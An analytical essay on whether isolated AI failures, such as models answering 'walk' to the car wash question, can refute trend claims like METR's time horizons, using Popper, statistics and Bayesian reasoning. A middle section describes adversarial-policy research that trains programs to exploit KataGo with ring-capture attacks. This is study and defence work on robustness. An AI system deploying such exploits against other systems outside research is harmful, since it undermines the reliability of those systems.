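# Can isolated failures refute claims about the trend in AI capability?

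## Trend lines and failure examples: the two kinds of evidence

Arguments about how fast artificial intelligence is improving draw on two kinds of evidence. Organisations that track progress give the same large set of tasks to successive AI models and plot the average results against the models' release dates. An *aggregate trend claim* is a statement that average performance over many tasks has risen, or will rise, at some rate. Sceptics often reply with a leading model's wrong answer to a single question that most adults would find easy. A *failure counterexample* is one reported error, or a handful, offered against a claim about what AI can do. Most of the models in dispute are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text in reply to a request (the "prompt"), and that can now also write and run software.

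### The car wash question

Early in 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. A Hacker News thread about the example drew 943 comments.

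The widest test came from Opper, a company that routes its customers' requests to other firms' models. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, made each model choose between "walk" and "drive" and give its reasoning, with no further instructions. On a single try, 42 of the 53 wrongly answered "walk". He ran every model ten more times. Five answered correctly every time, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Thirty-three never answered correctly, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the remaining fifteen gave mixed answers. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model than GPT-5.2, answered correctly in seven of its ten runs.

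The repeats matter because some of the first results were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar passed its first try but failed all ten reruns, while GLM-4.7 failed its first try but passed six of ten reruns. A screenshot of either model's first answer would have been misleading about how the model usually performs.

Wunderlich also had a polling firm put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive, fewer than he expected. More than a quarter therefore gave the same answer as the failing models, though nobody knows how many read the question carefully. Opper sells tools for improving models' answers, so it has a commercial interest in errors that such tools might fix. Wunderlich also left each provider's default settings in place, so the results describe the models as a new customer would find them and may understate what they can do with better instructions or more computing time.

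Instructions make a large difference. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when the prompt contained only a template for structured reasoning. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts of the sort used in commercial products, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the wording and found that six of seven models preferred walking under all six phrasings. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving under all six, although it had chosen to drive only once in ten in Wunderlich's reruns. The two tests gave different distances and used different scoring methods, either of which might explain the gap. One compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two answers, and the other counted replies. Masking the distance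 shifted every model towards driving, so the mention of a short distance was evidently biasing the models towards walking, the wrong answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this effect salience bias.

The failure recurs across most of the models tested in early 2026, but its rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt. It may also be becoming less common. Opper's *I want to wash my car* records a later, undated session in which all six models chose to drive. One of them, Sonar Pro, mentioned the published "car wash test" in its answer, so its success is poor evidence of better reasoning.

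### METR's time horizon

In the same weeks, a graph from METR, a nonprofit research institute that tests AI models, was getting at least as much attention. On 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a technology world that seemed at times to be waiting eagerly for each update to the graph. METR made the graph because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret.

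A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. A model that scores 80% on 500 problems has failed 100 of them, but the score doesn't show which ones, or whether a person would have found them difficult. There is also no obvious way to compare 80% on one benchmark with 40% on another. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores can barely rise, so the benchmark becomes less useful for measuring further progress.

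METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks and records their times, though it uses estimates for some tasks. It then has AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps, attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the human time for a task to an agent's chance of success. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is one half. For example, METR estimates that a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task from this collection that takes a skilled person two hours.

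A model with a 50% success rate across a group of tasks can be much more reliable on some of them than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Three of the models that METR has measured also appear in Wunderlich's test, so the two kinds of evidence can stand next to each other:

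| Model | METR's value published | 50% time horizon | Car wash question: correct in ten tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's time horizon on software work, yet it told people to leave the car at home every time.

The horizon estimates have wide margins of error. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally because METR's collection had few very long tasks. METR had also moved to a larger task set in January 2026, so the last row and the first two are not strictly comparable. By May, METR was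 warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual values. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and growth since 2024 looks faster. In November 2026 METR published revised measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and it finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has a horizon of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Those two figures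 come through two news outlets, so they deserve some caution.

METR published a note in which one of the original study's main authors corrects common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A horizon of several hours also doesn't make it safe to hand over every shorter task, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks, because that would take roughly 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software, and the author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

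METR also says on its main page that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do any intellectual task that a person could do in two hours. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A question about running an errand is very different from any of these tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other widely used trend line comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from which models do well on it, and at the same time estimates each model's capability from the difficulty of what it passes. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they weren't tested on exactly the same benchmarks.

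Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The order changes with the subject. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, a record, but its 164 on software engineering was below Fable's 167.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Russian technology site iXBT reports both rates in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Index points have no everyday meaning, but they can be roughly converted into doublings of METR's horizon (the version that requires 80% success). Ramez Naam, a technology writer and a critic of both trend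 lines, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling has accompanied a rise of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to the recent pace on METR's own graph.

### Who relies on which

Forecasters rely most heavily on the trend lines. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, took the long-run doubling rate, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median guess to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she judged that forecast much too conservative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further. He now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, to happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones'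 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A reader whom Hanania quotes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* argues that the metrics show exponential growth and that "extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines", meaning that very powerful AI will come soon.

The people who produce the measurements tend to claim less. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it observed that AI agents could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant and that the practical effect of the rising scores was unclear. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it has found is mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and AI companies have concentrated their training.

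Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, are the best-known collectors of failures. For years they have published simple questions that leading models get wrong, and they take errors like answering "walk" to the car wash question as signs that the systems lack a dependable understanding of the physical and social world. Marcus's running dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander was over lists of such questions. On this view, average scores can rise while these errors persist, because the averages do not measure that understanding. Many people who shared the car wash question drew a blunter conclusion. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes sceptics on social media who took it as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all.

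The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also sceptics, but they put little weight on any one mistake and a lot on the gap between doing well on a benchmark and doing a job. METR's November update gave them some evidence of this gap. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and he welcomed METR's move towards such tasks.

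Other critics challenge the averages with arguments about measurement or with averages of their own. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that talk of "exponential" progress has no firm meaning because no existing measure of AI capability has a proper scale, on which each added unit stands for the same amount of improvement. Naam uses records of real work inside AI companies to calculate that, at an 80% success rate, models handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist may be up to ten times quicker, but Naam argues that this explains only part of the gap.

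Both camps can cite OpenAI's own figures. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Both camps accept that this unevenness, usually called *jaggedness*, exists.

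### The question

In late 2025, METR placed Claude Opus 4.5 on a trend line with a doubling time of about seven months or less. A few months later, the model got an easy question wrong ten times out of ten. Neither camp disputes either finding. The failure might contradict the trend claim, so that anyone who accepts the failure must reject the claim. It might make the claim less likely without ruling it out, in which case the size of the reduction matters. Or it might have no bearing on the claim.

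The answer may also depend on which claim is being made. "Average scores have risen at this rate" describes past measurements. "They will go on rising at this rate" is a forecast. "A model with a five-hour horizon can do five hours of a person's work" is an interpretation that METR itself rejects. A wrong answer about a car wash need not affect all three claims in the same way, but people on both sides switch between them, often within a single paragraph.

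## Which claims a single failure can contradict

Whether a wrong answer contradicts a claim depends on the claim's logical form. Ten wrong answers to the car wash question refute "Claude Opus 4.5 gets every everyday question right" but not "Claude Opus 4.5 gets most everyday questions right", which allows for some wrong answers.

| Form of claim | Example | What would contradict it | What one failure does |
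| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal | "The model solves every problem of this kind" | One genuine failure | Refutes it |
| Existential | "The model can solve a problem of this kind at least once" | Failure on every possible attempt, which nobody can check | Almost nothing |
| Generic | "Models can do arithmetic" | No agreed number of failures | Depends on how people read the claim |
| Statistical | "The model succeeds in 90% of cases" | More failures than chance would plausibly produce | Usually little, since the claim predicts some failures |
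| Trend | "The success rate has risen since 2024" | Later models that score no better on average | Nothing by itself |
| Forecast | "Models will reach this level by 2028" | The end of 2028, if no model has reached it | Nothing by itself |
| Mechanism | "It works by matching surface patterns", or "It has a model of the world" | A result that the mechanism rules out | Depends on further assumptions about how the mechanism produces answers |

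### "Always" and "never"

A *universal competence claim* is a statement that a system succeeds at every task of some kind. The philosopher of science Karl Popper based his account of scientific testing on how such statements are refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of successes can prove a universal statement, but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. "All As are X" means the same as "there is no A that is not X", so finding one A that is not X shows the statement is false.

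Sceptics' universal claims can be refuted in the same way. "No language model can answer the car wash question" means that every language model fails it. A single correct answer is enough to disprove that claim, and Claude Opus 4.6 has answered the question correctly more than once.

A single success refutes a claim that a model cannot do something if "can" means "does so at least once", but people who say that a system can do something generally mean that it can do it again. A model that guesses between two options will be right about half the time. The one lucky success of Perplexity's Sonar refutes "Sonar never chooses to drive" but hardly refutes "Sonar cannot work out that the car has to come too".

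Popper also said that a counter-instance has to be genuine. He thought a single conflicting observation was never sufficient in practice, because a biased observer or a measurement error can make a claim look refuted when it isn't. Similarly, a badly worded question or a wrong answer key can make an AI system appear to fail. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which follows an agreed procedure but which a later court can overturn.

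Refuting a universal claim also leaves open how close it was to the truth. "The model does not solve every problem" is true whether the model solves 99% of them or 1%. Popper thought that a false theory could be closer to the truth than its rival, and he tried to define closeness by comparing their true and false consequences. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that his definitions do not work when the theories are false, which is when they would be useful. Measuring how often an AI system succeeds is a simpler way to compare two imperfect claims about it.

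### Claims about rates

Claims about success rates gave Popper trouble, as he acknowledged in 1934. Strictly speaking, no series of results can contradict a probability. Suppose that a model succeeds in 90% of cases and that each try is independent of the others. The chance of *k* failures in *n* tries is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k).

The chance of ten failures in ten tries is then 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Because that chance isn't zero, even ten straight failures are logically compatible with a 90% success rate.

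Scientists deal with this by adopting a rejection rule, under which they treat a sufficiently improbable result as if the hypothesis had ruled it out. One common rule is to reject the hypothesis if results at least as bad as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time if the hypothesis were true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo notes in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) that people often liken Popper's falsification to the approach of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who held that experiments exist to give the facts a chance to disprove a hypothesis.

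For a claimed 90% success rate and ten tries, the numbers are:

| Failures in ten tries | Chance of at least this many if the claim is true |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Under the 5% rule, four failures are enough to reject the claim. One failure is no evidence against it, since about two batches in three would contain at least one if the claim were true. The threshold is a convention, and a 1% rule would require five failures. Popper insisted that people agree beforehand on what will count as a refutation, because otherwise they can adjust the rule after seeing the result.

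A single failure is stronger evidence against a claimed accuracy when that accuracy is very high. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, as its company claims, the chance that it gets the first randomly chosen question wrong is one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't apply when people pick a question because the model fails it, as they usually do with viral examples.

A claimed success rate can apply to a single prompt or to a kind of task. A *failure instance* is one prompt that a system gets wrong, and a *failure class* is the kind of task that the prompt is said to represent. Opus 4.5's ten wrong answers are more than enough to reject the claim that it gets this question right 90% of the time. They don't provide ten pieces of evidence about errands or common sense, because Wunderlich asked the same question ten times. Estimating a failure rate for the class requires sampling different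 questions from it.

A single failure cannot contradict an *aggregate trend claim*, which is about how average results change over time. On a benchmark of 500 problems, one wrong answer lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, and the published score already includes it. Similarly, a model with a five-hour 50% time horizon, as METR defines it, is expected to fail about half of five-hour tasks, so finding one it cannot do is consistent with the measurement. Evidence against the trend would have to include average results from at least two dates.

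In Wunderlich's data, GPT-5.2 did much worse on the question than the older GPT-5. This is strong evidence against the claim that each new model is at least as good as the last one at everything. Average performance can still rise, though, if newer models do better on enough other questions.

Popper distinguished immutable laws from trends, which can end if the conditions behind them change. The rise in scores between 2019 and 2026 is a trend, so a forecast that it will continue assumes that those conditions will persist. A wrong answer in 2026 doesn't contradict a forecast about 2028 unless the forecaster also said that models would have stopped making that error by 2026.

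### Generic statements and loose praise

Much of the public argument uses sentences that don't specify any rate, such as "models can do arithmetic" and "chatbots make things up". Linguists call these *generics*, general statements without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". "Ravens are black", for example, doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the examples "tigers are striped", "a duck lays eggs" and "ticks carry Lyme disease". People accept all three, even though male ducks lay no eggs and many ticks don't carry the disease.

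Some generics tolerate more exceptions than others. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that every dog be a mammal, while "ravens are black" is still true if one raven is white. The two sentences have the same grammar, so listeners have to work out from context how many exceptions the speaker would accept. One listener may take "models can do arithmetic" to mean "models get most sums right", and another may take it to mean "you can rely on a model to add up your accounts". A single wrong sum would refute only the second interpretation.

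*Generics in science communication* tested how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific conclusions. Overall, participants took generic conclusions to apply more widely than conclusions in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". They also rated past-tense conclusions as more credible. Earlier work that tested only laypeople found no difference in breadth between generics and the past tense, so the effect may depend on who is reading. Still, "the model solved 80% of these problems" is safer than "the model solves these problems", and readers may be more inclined to believe it.

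Generics about failures have the same weakness. According to the striking property hypothesis, people accept a generic more readily when it concerns something consequential, especially something harmful. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* includes the example "sharks bite swimmers." If the hypothesis is right, people could accept "chatbots give dangerous advice" after a few alarming cases, but would need many more cases to accept "chatbots give good advice."

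Promotional phrases are a second problem because they often start out as statistics. A company might call a model "PhD-level" because its average score on a set of science questions matches that of people with doctorates. A customer could reasonably take the phrase to mean that the model will avoid mistakes that no one with a doctorate would make. "Solved" has a strict meaning in game theory, where a game is solved once someone has worked out the result of perfect play. When applied to a benchmark, it may mean only that the best models score close to 100%.

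If someone calls a model "PhD-level", a critic can fairly respond by pointing to a childish mistake it made. The phrase suggests that the model performs at that level on every task, and the mistake shows that it doesn't. But the mistake doesn't show that the average score didn't rise, because the average doesn't depend on the phrase being true.

### KataGo and the word "superhuman"

The claim that an AI is "superhuman" has had its most thorough test in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program when researchers attacked it, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues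 (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

They then trained another program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see the weights. When KataGo played without search, the first version of the adversary learned to trick it into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. The team fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games against the repaired program.

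A new adversary, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, found a different attack. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to amateurs, although it beats a program that beats professionals. People can also learn its method. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The expert was already a skilled player, so a beginner might not be able to do the same.

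KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: more training on positions from known attacks, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a different type of neural network. The table gives the results of new or retrained adversaries against each program, starting with the undefended one.

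| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, against a new trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
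| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new attack in the sixth row, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. This attack does not involve rings. The two rows for the nine-round defence come from separate adversaries. The one that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, so the defences made attacks harder, but none made them impossible.

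These results refute the claim that KataGo beats every human, and the more interesting claim that a program far above human level on average will avoid blunders that ordinary players avoid. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack. More search doesn't remove KataGo's weakness, even at ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

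KataGo's exploitable weaknesses don't show that it plays badly in ordinary games. It remains far better than any person against opponents who try to win in the usual way, and Go programs did improve from amateur to professional level and beyond. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although KataGo had been in wide use since 2019. An average over normal games would therefore not have revealed them.

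Tseng and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman, but their references include an online post entitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. People can hold either view while accepting the same game results, because "superhuman" has two readings. KataGo is superhuman if the word means "better than people on average", but not if it means "no person can beat it".

The KataGo result is also a much better counterexample than most viral ones. The 97% figure comes from 1,000 games, and the researchers identified a class of failure that they could reproduce at will. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that it had never trained against. One lost game would have shown only that KataGo isn't perfect, which everyone already knew because Go has around 10^172 possible positions and perfect play is out of reach.

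The work also refuted, or at least badly damaged, a claim about the cause of the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that it might come from the program's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbouring patches. Such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that method might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a program of professional strength on a vision transformer, a network without that restriction. The program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack. They concluded that the convolutional design isn't the cause, though they left open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness. Of the remaining explanations, they mainly suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself.

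### What one case can show about a mechanism

The best precedent for learning about a mechanism from a single case comes from cognitive neuropsychology, which studies people with brain damage in order to understand undamaged minds. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, made the case for studying patients one at a time. The argument rests on four assumptions, which Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, set out:

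- The mind consists of separate components.
- Local brain damage can impair one component and leave others intact.
- Everyone's mind has roughly the same components in the same arrangement.
- Brain damage removes or impairs components but does not create substantially new ones.

Given these assumptions, one patient can settle a question about everybody. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the lost ability must depend on something that the other does not need. An average over many patients could hide this, because different patients have different damage. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes a patient, JB, who had a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech. Her case supports the idea of a separate mental system for briefly holding speech sounds, which the researchers say would have been hard to establish from healthy people alone.

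The lost ability may simply have been harder, so that any damage would have affected it first. Neuropsychologists address this possibility with a *double dissociation*, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. The standard example in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* is that damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding.

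*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* credits Schmidt and Biafora with a short proof of what a double dissociation rules out. Suppose a single process of strength *p* determines both scores, so that C = f(p) and D = g(p), and neither score ever falls when *p* rises. Now suppose C is lower in case 1 than in case 2, while D is higher in case 1. Then *p* would have to be lower in case 1 to explain C and higher to explain D, which is impossible, so at least two processes must determine the scores.

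This argument applies directly to AI because it does not depend on assumptions about brains. METR estimated a shorter time horizon for GPT-5 than for Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5 did far better on the car wash question. If both differences are real, no single "general ability" can determine both results. The difference in horizons is uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 included GPT-5's value. Even if both differences were certain, they would refute only the theory that one ability explains every score. The average score could still rise, whether models have one underlying ability or many.

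Inferring a particular mechanism from a failure is much harder, even with patients. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, accept that patients' deficits constrain theories of the mind, but argue that too many mechanisms can produce the same deficit. Their example is RV, a man with damage to the left frontal lobe. Shown shapes made from filled squares in a grid, he took longer over the more complex ones, but healthy people did not. The obvious explanation was that the grid lines had overloaded a damaged component for detecting lines and corners.

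Further tests counted against this. Removing the grid lines made the effect of complexity disappear, but it didn't make RV any faster overall. Adding random visual clutter to shapes without a grid didn't bring the effect back. Kosslyn and Intriligator proposed instead that RV's system for recognising shapes had slowed down, so that an intact system for recording locations finished first whenever a grid was available. On this account, RV's odd performance came from a healthy component doing a job it doesn't normally do.

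Researchers in the field have also become more careful about unusual patients. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, a study of 64 people with damage to the same region of the brain, warns against arguing from "one black swan". A patient with a striking deficit may have been unusual before the injury, or may have been noticed because the deficit was striking. The study still calls dissociations uniquely powerful for theory, especially when other researchers replicate them and compare them with the full range of similar patients.

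Two of Caramazza's assumptions fail for chatbots, or at least need separate evidence. One patient can stand for everyone only because people's minds have roughly the same structure. AI models differ in their design and training, and their results on the car wash question varied widely. Several Go programs did share the ring weakness, but researchers had to test those programs to find that out.

The assumption about damage has no obvious equivalent for chatbots. A neuropsychologist compares a patient with healthy people to find out what is missing. A chatbot that says "walk" is working normally, and there is no healthy version to compare it with.

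Researchers can get evidence about the mechanism behind a failure by changing one thing at a time. *The Model Says Walk* did this for the car wash question with its masked-distance test. Wang and colleagues compared Go positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and traced the difference in KataGo's response to a few channels in one layer of its network. In both studies, a lone failure would not have provided this evidence.

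A single answer of "walk" refutes the claim that the model always uses an accurate picture of the situation before it answers. It doesn't show whether the model lacks such a picture or has one and failed to use it. Psychologists and linguists call what a system is able to do its *competence*, and what it does in a particular test its *performance*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could go from always right to always wrong when the surrounding prompt changed, so it is hard to infer its competence from any single answer.

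People who say a model "only matches surface patterns" can attribute a wrong answer to a misleading pattern and a right answer to a helpful one, so neither counts against their claim. Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis, which he thought could explain any human behaviour and so could never be refuted. People who believe that a model understands the world can protect their view just as easily by blaming every failure on the prompt. Either side could make its claim testable by specifying in advance some new questions about errands, in unfamiliar wording, and which answers would change its mind.

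## How much one failure should change an estimate

A wrong answer can be evidence against a claim without contradicting it. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model fails 2% of easy questions, and another is that it fails 1%. A failure on a random easy question then has a likelihood ratio of two in favour of the 2% hypothesis.

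Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a change of opinion:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Someone who started with even odds would now have odds of two to one, or a probability of 67%. If the failure had been equally probable under both hypotheses, the odds would not change, however silly the mistake.

The calculation only works with hypotheses that give each failure a probability, which "AI is improving fast" doesn't do. A time horizon implies a probability through the curve that METR fits to each model's results.

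### METR's success curve

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the formula for a model's chance of success, *p*:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- *t* is the time that a skilled person needs for the task.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

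If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is σ(0), or one half. If those logarithms are base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *β*. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model.

The examples here use an illustrative slope of 0.6 per doubling. This puts the 80% time horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio METR reported in its original study.

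### One random failure

On its enlarged set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR's one-minute tasks include looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Suppose a sceptic thinks the true horizon is 160 minutes, and the model then fails a one-minute task picked at random.

For a 320-minute horizon, log₂ 320 is 8.32, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 4.99. The chance of failure is 1/(1 + e^4.99), or about 0.7%. The same calculation gives about 1.2% for a 160-minute horizon, so the failure favours the shorter horizon by about 1.8 to 1. Someone who was 80% sure of the longer horizon, and considered only these two possibilities, should still be 69% sure of it.

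A failure on an even easier task would hardly help the sceptic. As tasks get shorter, both chances of failure shrink at nearly the same rate, and their ratio approaches a maximum of e^0.6, or about 1.82. A failure on a three-second task is much more embarrassing than one on a one-minute task, but it does little more to distinguish between these two horizons.

The further apart two estimates are, the more strongly a failure favours the lower one. The same failure favours a 32-minute horizon over a 320-minute one by about 7 to 1. It can also test the trend. If horizons double every seven months and a model has a 320-minute horizon today, the horizon a year ago would have been about 98 minutes. One failure on a random one-minute task favours no progress over the past year, rather than a continued trend, by only 2.8 to 1. The full test, with hundreds of tasks and several attempts at each, provides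 far more evidence about whether the trend continued.

These ratios depend partly on the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. METR has tried multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, because people fail even trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 tries.

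| Curve | Failure rate at 320 minutes | Failure rate at 160 minutes | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 0.67% | 1.22% | 1.8 |
| Logistic, multiplied by 0.995 | 1.17% | 1.71% | 1.5 |
| Constant chance of failure per minute | 0.22% | 0.43% | 2.0 |

The failure rates differ by a factor of five, but a single failure is weak evidence under all three curves. It is weakest under the 0.995 version because part of that curve's failure rate comes from slips that any model could make, whatever its horizon.

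Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a separate difficulty for each task and found that a sizable share were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. If the failed one-minute task was as hard as a typical 22-minute one, the failure rates rise to 9% and 15%. The failure is then much less surprising, but the likelihood ratio only drops to 1.7.

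Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises as the time a task takes humans increases from two minutes to 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model's failure on a two-minute task is therefore barely stronger evidence against its ability than a failure on a 25-minute task, even though the shorter task is much easier according to METR's curve.

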